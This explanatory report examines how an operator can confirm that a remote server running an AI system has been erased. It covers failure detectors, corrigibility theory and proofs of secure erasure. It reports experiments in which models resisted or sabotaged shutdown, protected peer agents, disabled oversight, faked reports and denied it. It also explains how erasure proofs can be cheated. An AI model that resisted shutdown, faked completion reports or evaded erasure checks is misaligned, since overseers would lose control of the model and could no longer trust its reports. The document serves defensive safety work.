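They also outline a practical detector. Every machine regularly sends out a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. If a heartbeat is overdue, the detector suspects that the sender has stopped. If the heartbeat then arrives, the detector drops the suspicion and allows that machine more time. This works well for slow machines because their late heartbeats correct the detector's mistakes. But no heartbeat arrives from a server that somebody has unplugged from the network, or from one whose AI system withholds its heartbeats,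 so the detector never corrects its mistake.

Chandra and Toueg also assume that every message to a working machine eventually arrives and that a crashed machine never recovers. Neither assumption holds for the example server, because its link is dead and somebody could switch the server back on.

In this theory, a crash means only that a machine has halted. Even a perfect failure detector, with no missed crashes and no false alarms, would show only that the server had stopped, and the 500 GB file could still be on its drives.

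An operator's response to a suspicion therefore matters. Chandra and Toueg design their algorithms so that a detector's mistakes can delay a decision but can't make it wrong. The same approach suits a wipe. If the silent server turns out to be alive, revoking its credentials or sending a technician will have done little harm, whereas closing the case could do a great deal. Chandra and Toueg also mention Isis, an earlier system that forces a machine to crash if the detector has wrongly suspected it, so that the suspicion becomes true. Cutting a silent server off from its power or network follows the same logic.

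### A suspicion score that rises with silence

Some detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. The best known is the phi accrual detector, by Hayashibara and colleagues, which many distributed programs use. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* gives the formula:

φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t))

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat. The detector fits a bell curve to the past gaps between heartbeats, and F(t) is the share of that curve below t. So 1 − F(t) is the chance that a normal heartbeat would be at least this late. A φ of 1 means that one normal heartbeat in ten would be this late, and a φ of 3 means that one in a thousand would.

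Suppose the example server had been sending a heartbeat every second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. φ would reach 3 after about 1.6 seconds of silence and 8 after about 2.1 seconds. On a less regular network, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, φ would reach those values after about 2.5 and 3.8 seconds. The detector's main advantage is that it adjusts to network conditions. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* explains that the detector requires a longer silence before it suspects a machine when the network becomes slow or unreliable.

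Ten seconds after the link in the example went dead, φ on the less regular network would be about 72, so the odds against a heartbeat being that late by chance would be 10⁷² to one. That is overwhelming evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what, because φ would be the same after a cut cable, a hung server or a finished wipe.

### How much silence is worth

To judge from silence whether the system was erased, the operator needs to estimate how likely each outcome was beforehand and how likely each was to produce silence. Suppose an order has a 0.9 chance of arriving, and a wipe has a 0.95 chance of succeeding once the order arrives. Before the operator listens for a reply, the chance of erasure is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

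Suppose also that a server sends nothing if it has been erased or never received the command, and that it reports an error half the time if the wipe failed.

| Outcome | Chance beforehand | Chance that it leaves silence | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.855 | 1 | 0.855 |
| Order never arrived | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Order arrived, wipe failed | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |

The last column adds up to 0.9775, the overall chance of hearing nothing. Given silence, the probability that the system was erased is 0.855 / 0.9775, or about 0.875. Silence raises the operator's estimate by just two percentage points because it rules out only the failed wipes that would have reported an error, and there were few of those.

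Silence can even be evidence against erasure. Suppose that the server acknowledges every order before it starts to wipe, and that one acknowledgement in ten gets lost. If the acknowledgement arrives, the chance of erasure rises to 0.95, because the only remaining doubt is whether the wipe worked. If it doesn't arrive, the order most likely never reached the server, and the chance of erasure falls to 0.45.

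Silence is much more valuable when a surviving server would almost certainly make itself heard. Imagine a second channel that shares nothing with the first, such as a radio transmitter that repeats the server's heartbeat, over which the operator would hear any surviving server with probability 0.99. Only one survivor in a hundred would then be silent, and silence on that channel gives

0.855 / (0.855 + 0.145 × 0.01) ≈ 0.998

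The doubt about erasure has fallen from about one in eight to about one in 600, even though the operator still hasn't received a message. It fell because the operator now has good reason to expect a surviving system to send one.

### When one fault blocks both channels

That calculation treats the two channels as independent, but a common-cause failure can block both at once. If a digger cuts the cable that carries both channels out of the building, the order doesn't arrive and the heartbeats stop reaching the operator, who sees the same silence that a successful wipe would produce.

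Let b be the share of failed deliveries in which the same fault also silences the second channel. The chance of a server that survives in silence is then

0.1 × (b + 0.01 × (1 − b)) + 0.045 × 0.01

and the estimate after silence changes as follows.

| Failed deliveries that also silence the second channel | Chance that the silent server is erased |
|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.987 |
| 50% | 0.944 |
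| All | 0.895 |

Even a 10% overlap makes the remaining doubt nearly eight times larger. Complete overlap removes most of the gain, leaving only the part that comes from servers that received the order but failed to wipe, since the operator would still hear from those servers over the second channel.

The example server is in a worse position because all its ports share the one dead link. The operator would hear nothing whether or not the wipe worked, so the silence gives no reason to change the estimated probability that it worked.

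A single cause can disable both the command channel and the heartbeat channel, even if they use separate cables. Both may draw power from one supply, rely on the same expired certificate, or run firmware with the same bug. An AI system that has taken over the server could also block the command and stop the heartbeats.

In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray described two working computers connected by a phone line that breaks. Each computer treats the other as down and takes over, and their databases begin to differ. Gray and his colleagues found that a reliable system needs at least three machines. A third machine could serve as an outside check on a wipe, but only if it doesn't monitor the server through the same phone line.

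The overlap b is hard to estimate from a wiring diagram. A better way is to unplug the main link during a drill and see what else stops transmitting.

### What repeating the order buys

Repeating the command works well against random losses. If each attempt has an independent 0.9 chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of three arrives is 0.999. The chance of erasure, before listening for a reply, rises from 0.855 to 0.949. More attempts can't raise it above 0.95 if the remaining failures come from something like a firmware bug, because the same drive will mishandle the command every time.

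Repeating the order also makes silence somewhat more informative. If a server that can't complete the wipe has an independent 0.5 chance of reporting an error each time it receives the order, then the chance of erasure after three attempts and continued silence is about 0.99.

This depends on the losses being independent. Suppose instead that half of the original 0.1 chance of non-delivery comes from a cut link, which stops every attempt. Then the chance of erasure before the operator starts listening can't exceed 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, however often the operator sends the order. Unlimited attempts followed by unbroken silence would raise it only to about 0.95, while an operator who assumed independence would be almost certain that the system had been erased.

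If the first few orders go unanswered, sending the next one by a different route is better than repeating it over the same link. Keeping the order queued also helps in case the link recovers, but a queued order can arrive late. If a relay holds a copy for a month and somebody rebuilds the server for other work in the meantime, the order will erase the wrong system. An expiry date on each order prevents this, but the order will then do nothing to a server that comes back online after that date.

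## When the AI system may resist the order or report it falsely

Suppose the link in the example recovers the next day and the server sends "wipe complete". If the AI system had administrator rights on the server, it may have written that message itself. The operator would then be relying on the software it wanted to erase to carry out the order, check the result and report it, and a system able to block the wipe could also fake the report.

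Such a message proves little. Suppose the link works and the operator sees a 5% chance that the AI system would block the wipe and report success. If the system doesn't do this, the wipe succeeds with probability 0.95, as before, and the server reports the result truthfully.

| What happened | Chance beforehand | Sends "wipe complete" | Chance after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wipe worked | 0.9025 | Always | 0.9475 |
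| The wipe failed through an ordinary fault | 0.0475 | Never | 0 |
| The AI system blocked the wipe and faked the report | 0.05 | Always | 0.0525 |

A message reporting successful erasure rules out an ordinary fault, but it slightly raises the probability that the system is faking the erasure. Asking again doesn't help, because the system can repeat the false report. A nonce and a valid signature don't help either if the system can use the signing key.

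The 5% depends partly on whether the AI system would try to fake a report and partly on what it can reach. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into actions. A model asked to send an email outputs a request, which has no effect unless a program with access to the account carries it out. If the wipe and reporting programs run on the server's management computer (the BMC), under credentials the AI system has never held, the system has far less opportunity to fake a report.

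### What accepting shutdown requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They don't expect this by default, since a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. They study an agent that has a shutdown button and maximises expected utility. They set five requirements for its utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score.

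1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other systems, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

More broadly, they want a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. For a remote wipe, broken measures would include a wipe program that no longer runs and a reporting program that has lost its network connection.

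Simply rewarding shutdown doesn't meet these requirements. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the shutdown button from being pressed. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting it pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

### Utility indifference

A possible remedy is to set the reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines guarding against an AI's defection by having someone sit with a finger on a detonator. An AI with its own motives could take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

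In Soares and colleagues' notation, U_N is the utility function for normal work, U_S is the one that rewards shutting down, and a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button.

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E means the expected value. The adjustment f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not somebody presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Once somebody presses the button, f(a) is fixed, so the agent does whatever scores best under U_S.

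But the adjustment also compensates the agent for damaging its ability to shut down. Suppose an indifferent agent manages the example server and could free disk space by deleting the wipe program.

| | Keep the wipe program | Delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility from normal work, if no order comes | 100 | 100.1 |
| Expected shutdown utility, if the order comes | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment f | 100 | 1,100.1 |
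| Total, if the order comes | 100 | 100.1 |

The agent deletes the program for a gain of 0.1, because the adjustment offsets the whole penalty of 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does this however small the gain and however large the penalty. In their example, an agent that writes software for construction machinery won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command.

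The same result applies to the reporting path. A reporting program, its signing key and a spare network route use resources every day. If they are useful only after an erasure order, an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain them. It could remove them during routine cleanup without intending to deceive anyone, and the operator would find out only when the order went unanswered.

According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles. Their version has a related fault. They imagine a coin toss that gives the agent 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 units. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because its calculation counts only cases where nobody presses the button.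 An indifferent agent may therefore arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly.

Indifference to the shutdown order doesn't guarantee an honest report. After the order arrives, the agent's behaviour depends on what U_S, its utility function for shutdown, rewards. If U_S rewards getting a "wipe complete" message to the operator, a false message scores as well as a real erasure. If it rewards only the erasure, the agent has no reason to send a report. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining safe shutdown is itself difficult.

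### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to give a system a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its exact value to a human, U, on a scale where being off is worth zero. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

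If the human knows U and never makes a mistake, the human permits the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of either alternative, and is more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that wants what the human wants therefore benefits from letting the human control the switch.

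Real people make mistakes. If π(U) is the chance that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U, the robot should wait when

E[π(U) · U] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −40. Acting at once is worth 5 on average. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting for the human to decide is worth 9 − 13e, so the robot should wait if e is below about 31%. If the robot later becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if e is below about 4%. If it becomes certain, it has no reason to wait for a human who ever makes mistakes.

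Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these forms typically unrealistic. It allows any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The main objection is that uncertainty helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues had already made this point in 2015, with the example of a system designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The system may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and will try to find out. But it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people by switching it off, because the mistake is in the goal its designers gave it.

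Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that a human's request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if the human expresses strong concern. This is a good reply for a system that treats human objections as evidence about what it ought to do, but it doesn't help with the system in the drug example, which treats them only as a measure of satisfaction.

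A remote system that defers to humans must also verify who sent the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Thornley's proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. According to Thorstad, the theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and doesn't care about manipulating the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

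Thornley proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). Such an agent would still prefer a good ten-minute run to a bad one, but it would have no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one. It would therefore gain nothing from a false "wipe complete" report that only gave it more time to run.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way on small grid puzzles, where the agents collect coins and can delay their own shutdown. They scored each agent's neutrality by the formula

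Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the chance that the run has length l. With two possible lengths, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when each is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the best possible neutrality and also collected nearly as many coins as they could within each length.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent collect much less than it could. If the best short run collects one coin and the best long run collects two, an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets two, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares runs only with others of the same length, differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

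That drawback might be acceptable if shutdown resistance is a serious danger, but Thorstad doubts the theorem shows this. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks. This is reasonable, but it depends on the agent giving weight to the request. POST removes the motive for a longer run whether or not the agent does so, but it gives the agent no reason to send an honest report.

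### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, has run the best-known experiments on whether current models resist shutdown. In an early test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

The full study, by Schlatter and colleagues, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The researchers gave each model maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, they told it that using the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

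According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were given no instruction about it. Instructing the models to allow shutdown made a large difference, but a much smaller one for Grok 4.

| Instruction in the user's message | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if that interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
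| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Most models became more likely to resist when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, as Perez notes, and News Ghana reports a rate of 97% for Grok 4. Developers can use the system prompt for standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's messages. An operator shouldn't assume that a standing order to accept erasure works better there.

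A small independent test supports the basic finding. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, resisted in about 15% of 100 runs when the instruction was in the system prompt. Palisade had reported 23.4% in 1,000 runs. The 95% confidence intervals, 8% to 22% and 20.9% to 26.1%, overlap slightly.

### Systems that protect each other

In Palisade's tests, having a task to finish gave the model a motive to resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published on September 23, 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff removed that motive and tested whether AI agents placed together would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, Financial Express reports.

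The agents had no task before the shutdown except to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). Interference with the shutdown was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown seemed more final. Explicitly banning interference reduced it but did not eliminate it. Interference was also less common when the other agents did not know the one facing shutdown, and when the surroundings presented shutdown as routine. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost stopped it, but the rate rose again if the task triggered the shutdown.

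Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also found models using deception and sabotage to keep other models running, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) found that when models made decisions about their own shutdown, the presence of another AI system raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows theoretically that agents that would each accept shutdown alone can resist it collectively once they take account of one another.

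For these reasons, a second AI agent is a poor choice for confirming a wipe. An operator might ask a monitoring agent on the same network whether the first agent is gone, and treat its answer as independent evidence. But if the two agents tend to protect each other, that tendency could cause both a blocked wipe and a false confirmation. This would be a common-cause failure even if the agents ran on separate machines with separate power and network links.

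### Ambiguous instructions and artificial settings

The simplest explanation for Palisade's results is that the models were confused, because a warning of shutdown didn't clearly cancel their instruction to solve problems. To address this, Palisade ran further tests with clearer instructions, and TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Grok 4 and o3 still resisted shutdown. Palisade admitted that it had no robust explanation for the behaviour.

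Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, asked three leading models to comply and told them exactly how, by continuing to request the next task. The resistance disappeared completely, which is strong evidence that confusion caused much of it in Palisade's task. Confusion explains less of the interference that Knecht and colleagues found, because their agents had no competing task.

The evidence on permanence, which matters most for erasure, is mixed. Palisade saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, and Knecht and colleagues found more interference with shutdowns that were harder to reverse. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, the resistance again vanished. Perhaps giving a good reason matters more than whether the shutdown is permanent. An erasure order that goes through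 the AI system should include the reason, the priority and the exact steps, which takes almost no effort.

The artificial settings are a more lasting problem. Perez notes that the dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody has measured how often such behaviour occurs in real use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a misalignment rate of about 16% for resisting shutdown, one of the lowest rates among the motives they examined. Thorstad adds that none of Palisade's tasks involved significant harm and that one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions.

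A model that suspects it is being tested might resist more than it would in real use, as if playing a part, or it might behave better. The second possibility makes drills less reliable. An operator can learn how a server's drives behave by wiping a spare one a hundred times, but a hundred obedient responses from the AI system during drills are weaker evidence of what it would do when the order is real.

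### Evidence on false reports

None of these shutdown experiments tested whether an AI system would falsely report its own erasure. Palisade counted the problems a model answered after the shutdown warning, and Knecht and colleagues counted interference with another agent's shutdown. Some models in the second study discussed how to hide their interference from alerts, according to the Bulgarian news article *ИИ иска право на самозащита*. The article gives no indication of how often these discussions happened.

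The closest evidence comes from tests of other kinds of deception, several of which Perez collects. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found models that covertly disabled their oversight and then denied it, keeping up the deception when answering over 85% of follow-up questions. In tests by Lu and colleagues (2026), financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when confronted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it.

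These results make a false "wipe complete" report plausible, but they don't show how likely it is. To measure that, researchers would need to let a model control both the wipe and the report, then check the storage by a route the model can't influence. They would also need to distinguish deliberate false reports from mistakes, because a model may mistakenly report success when a delete command has left copies behind.

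Without such a measurement, the 5% in the opening example remains a guess. If the true figure were 0.1%, the same message would leave a doubt of about one in 950, and if it were 20%, more than one in five. An operator can avoid depending on that guess by using evidence that the AI system can't imitate or alter, such as the answer to a challenge that the server can answer only after overwriting its memory, or a statement signed by separate protected hardware.

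## Proving erasure by filling the memory

A server whose memory is full of random data has no room left for an AI system. An operator can therefore send enough random data to fill the memory and then ask for it back. A server that returns the data correctly must have stored it, overwriting its old contents. An AI system in control of the server can't make up the reply, because it can't reproduce random data it hasn't stored. Computer scientists call this exchange a proof of secure erasure.

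### The counting argument

Take a device with N bits of writable memory. The verifier picks N bits at random, so all 2^N possible strings are equally likely, and sends them to the device. Suppose the device secretly keeps k bits of its old contents. That leaves N − k bits for the new data, and those bits can be in only 2^(N−k) different states. When the verifier asks for the string, the device's answer can depend only on the state it is in, so it can answer correctly for at most 2^(N−k) of the 2^N strings. Its chance of passing is at most

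2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^(−k)

A device that keeps 20 old bits passes about once in a million attempts, and one that keeps a 16-byte password practically never passes. The result does not depend on the memory size N, so the argument works as well for a server as for a sensor with 8 KB.

Compressing the new data to make room doesn't help, because random data hardly compresses. According to *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing* (Husain, Ko and colleagues, 2012), at most one string in 2^r has a description more than r bits shorter than itself.

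The argument holds only if the device has no storage that the verifier doesn't know about and produces the answer without outside help. Both conditions are harder to guarantee for a server than for a sensor.

### Sending the random data

Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) as a way to clear possible malware off cheap devices before installing new software. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) describes the simplest version, in which the verifier sends a nonce as large as the device's memory and the device sends it back. The verifier has to ignore anything that arrives before it has finished sending, because otherwise the device could return each block as it came in without storing it.

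Returning the whole nonce doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik's protocol uses a shorter answer.

1. The verifier sends random data as large as the device's writable memory, and the device stores it.
2. The device computes a keyed hash of the data, a fingerprint that depends on both the data and a key. It uses the last bits to arrive as the key.
3. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.

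The key arrives last, and the device can't begin computing the hash without it, so the device must first store everything else. It could compute an ordinary hash piece by piece, discarding each piece after processing it, and would never need to hold all the data at once.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) points out that the security argument is informal and doesn't specify what properties the keyed hash must have. According to Husain and colleagues, the protocol also relies on some trusted code in read-only memory.

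Husain and colleagues' own protocol delays the choice of hash function instead of the key. The verifier picks one function from a large family, computes the data's hash in advance, and names the function only after the device has stored the data. Any two different strings must have the same hash under at most a small fraction ε of the functions in the family. The researchers prove that a device that returns the correct hash with probability at least √ε must be storing almost as many bits as the data contains.

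One such family treats the data as a list of numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, picks a random point i, and computes

x₀ + x₁·i + x₂·i² + …

modulo a large prime. The 640 GB of accelerator memory in the example server would hold 80 billion 8-byte numbers. Two different lists of that length give the same result at fewer than 80 billion of roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible points, so ε is about 4 × 10^−9. A server that had kept a sizeable part of its old contents would therefore pass less than once in 15,000 attempts, and a second random point would make its chances far smaller. The verifier needs to keep only the point and the expected result, 16 bytes in all.

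### Growing the data from a short seed

Sending enough data to fill a device's memory is slow. *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) showed how to send a short nonce instead, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory. The obvious way to cheat is to keep only the nonce and recompute whatever the verifier asks for, so the computation must be one that the device can't do quickly without using the memory.

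Their method uses a graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point's label is the hash of the point's name and the labels of all the points with arrows leading into it. The nonce determines which hash function the device uses, so old labels are useless. The device works through the graph and fills its memory with labels. The verifier then asks for a few of them and expects quick answers.

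Researchers work out how much memory this takes by treating it as a game played with pebbles. A pebble on a point means the point's label is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a point only if every point with an arrow into it already has one, because the hash takes those points' labels as inputs. The player may pick up a pebble at any time to use it elsewhere. The number of pebbles corresponds to memory, and the number of moves corresponds to computing time. If nobody can finish the game quickly with fewer than 1,000 pebbles, a device with room for fewer than 1,000 labels can't answer quickly either. This conclusion assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, so that the only way to find a label is to compute it from its inputs.

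The graph needs so many crossing arrows that long paths remain whichever labels the device deletes. To recover a label at the end of such a path, the device has to recompute the whole path. In a simple chain, where each label depends only on the one before, the device could free 90% of its memory by storing every tenth label and recomputing any other with at most nine hashes.

Dziembowski and colleagues' protocol covers the entire memory, but the work grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) found a graph for which the work grows only slightly faster than the memory, but they could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, or 20 GB on the example server's accelerators. Their proof doesn't rule out that a server that passed still has the entire 500 GB weights file in the other 620 GB.

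### Keeping a distant helper out

All these protocols fail if the device can forward the verifier's questions to another computer with enough memory. Perito and Tsudik propose preventing this by jamming the radio signals of every other device nearby. Trujillo-Rasua objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. A metal cage around the device would also work, but neither method helps much with a server that its operator can reach only over a network.

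The verifier can also time the replies, a technique called distance bounding. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the question must come from no more than 150 metres away. Trujillo-Rasua considers an attacker who controls the whole network but is at least some distance δ from the verifier. He proves that no protocol can resist this attacker if δ is zero, and that a suitable protocol exists for any larger δ.

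His proof treats messages as abstract symbols and ignores how much memory they take up. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) found an attack on his protocol that the proof missed because of this simplification. After each question, the device could discard any stored data it would not need for later questions and use the space for something else. The proofs for their own protocols account for the size of the data in bits. The simplest protocol works as follows.

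1. The verifier sends random data in m blocks, and the device stores them.
2. The verifier picks a block at random, asks for it and times the reply.
3. The verifier repeats this for r rounds.
4. It accepts only if every block was correct and every reply arrived in time.

Between rounds the device can talk freely to a helper with unlimited memory and computing power, but the helper is too far away to answer within a round. A device that is missing a share f of the blocks passes each round with probability 1 − f, and passes the whole test with probability

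(1 − f)^r

Gil-Pons and colleagues chose the number of rounds, r, so that a device passing the test has erased 90% of an 8 KB memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker passes after erasing less. The simple formula gives 66 rounds, but they used 71 to allow for attackers who store something cleverer than whole blocks. If each block is 32 bytes, the memory holds 256 blocks, and the proven bound guarantees only 24 wrong answers among them, instead of the 25.6 that 10% would suggest.

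The number of rounds depends on the share of memory left unerased, not its total size. Proving that 1/32 of a memory is erased takes 3 rounds, while proving that 99% is erased takes hundreds. The method suits an AI system's weights because they are large. If the example server kept the 500 GB file in its accelerator memory, the server would be missing 78% of the blocks, and five questions would expose it more than 99.9% of the time. The same file takes up only 1.6% of the data drives, so catching it there takes about 420 questions. To catch 1 MB of credentials hidden in the accelerator memory, the verifier would have to ask over four million. A hash of the entire memory would also catch the credentials, but it takes so long to compute that the verifier can't use its timing to rule out a helper.

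Bursuc and colleagues also have two protocols that grow the blocks from a short seed. Each question covers only one block, so the graph needs many long paths to catch a cheating device reliably. In their graph, if a device keeps only R of the m labels it should have, at least m − R of the possible questions lead to a path too long for the device to recompute within a round. The device can also compute the labels in almost the same space that they finally occupy, so it needs little spare working memory, where it could hide something. Bursuc and colleagues calculate that 112 rounds would catch a program of at least 6 KB in a device with 100 KB, with the same 1 in 1,000 risk. This figure assumes the attacker never guesses, and their bound without that assumption is looser.

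Their lighter version uses small separate graphs with paths only 16 points long. It takes much less work, and it is secure as long as the device can't compute 16 hashes during a round.

### Seven protocols on three microcontrollers

In 2025, Gil-Pons and colleagues published the first comparison of these protocols on the same hardware. They tested seven protocols with six hash functions on three cheap Texas Instruments chips with clock speeds of 16 to 48 MHz. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. They erased 2 KB on the two slower chips and up to 8 KB on the fastest. The table gives total times in seconds with the fastest hash function in each case.

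| Protocol | Data exchanged | Work | Share erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito–Tsudik, 2010 | Grows with memory | Proportional to memory | All, but no formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame–Li, 2015 | Grows with memory | Proportional to memory | All, but no formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues, 2011 | Constant | Grows with the square of memory | All | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
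| Karvelas–Kiayias, 2014 | Constant | Slightly more than proportional | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Timed, random data, 2024 | Grows with memory and rounds | Proportional to memory | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Timed, full graph, 2024 | Grows with rounds | Slightly more than proportional | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Timed, light graph, 2024 | Grows with rounds | Proportional to memory | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

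Only the three timed protocols allow for an outside helper. In *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, Karame and Li (2015) noted the energy and time that existing proofs required on old sensors. They designed their protocol to improve on Perito and Tsudik's, but it was no faster on these chips.

No protocol was best in every test. On the two slower chips, the graph protocols spent most of their time hashing, so their speed depended heavily on the hash function. On the FR5994, filling 2 KB with the full graph took 8.6 seconds with a hash that used the chip's built-in encryption circuit and 218.7 seconds with Ascon, which NIST selected for small devices.

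Sending 8 KB to the CC2652 took most of the 23 seconds because its modern Bluetooth software adds a lot of overhead to each message. The older chips received their 2 KB quickly through a simple radio module. The CC2652 ran the quadratic protocol in 1.9 seconds, faster than all but one of the others, because each step takes little computation and 8 KB is a very small amount of memory.

The timed protocols were slow on the CC2652 because each reply took so long, which is more worrying. With the light graph, filling the memory took 0.6 seconds and the 71 questions took nearly all of the remaining 6.6 seconds, or about 93 milliseconds each. Light could travel 14,000 km and back in that time. A time limit that loose would exclude a helper only if the helper's own connection were slow. A real deployment would need radio hardware that replies far faster.

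Gil-Pons and colleagues were measuring speed, and they overwrote only a reserved part of each chip's memory. The erasing program must also stay in memory. On the CC2652, the code for the hash functions ranged from about 1 KB to 21 KB, so the largest was more than twice the size of the area the test erased.

### Scaling up to the example server

At 10 Gbit/s, sending enough random data to fill the server's 640 GB of accelerator memory takes 512 seconds. Filling 30 TB of storage takes about 6.7 hours. An operator could accept either delay for a planned decommissioning, but not in an emergency.

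The server has to hold all the random data at once. If the verifier filled one part at a time, an AI system could move the weights file to system memory or the drives while the accelerators were being filled, then move it back when the verifier got to the memory and drives. Including the 2 TB of system memory and the two system drives, the random data comes to about 37 TB, which takes more than eight hours to send.

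A seed would take almost no time to send, but the server would then have to do the computing. Based on its time on the CC2652, the quadratic protocol would take more than 300 years to fill 640 GB, even on hardware a million times faster.

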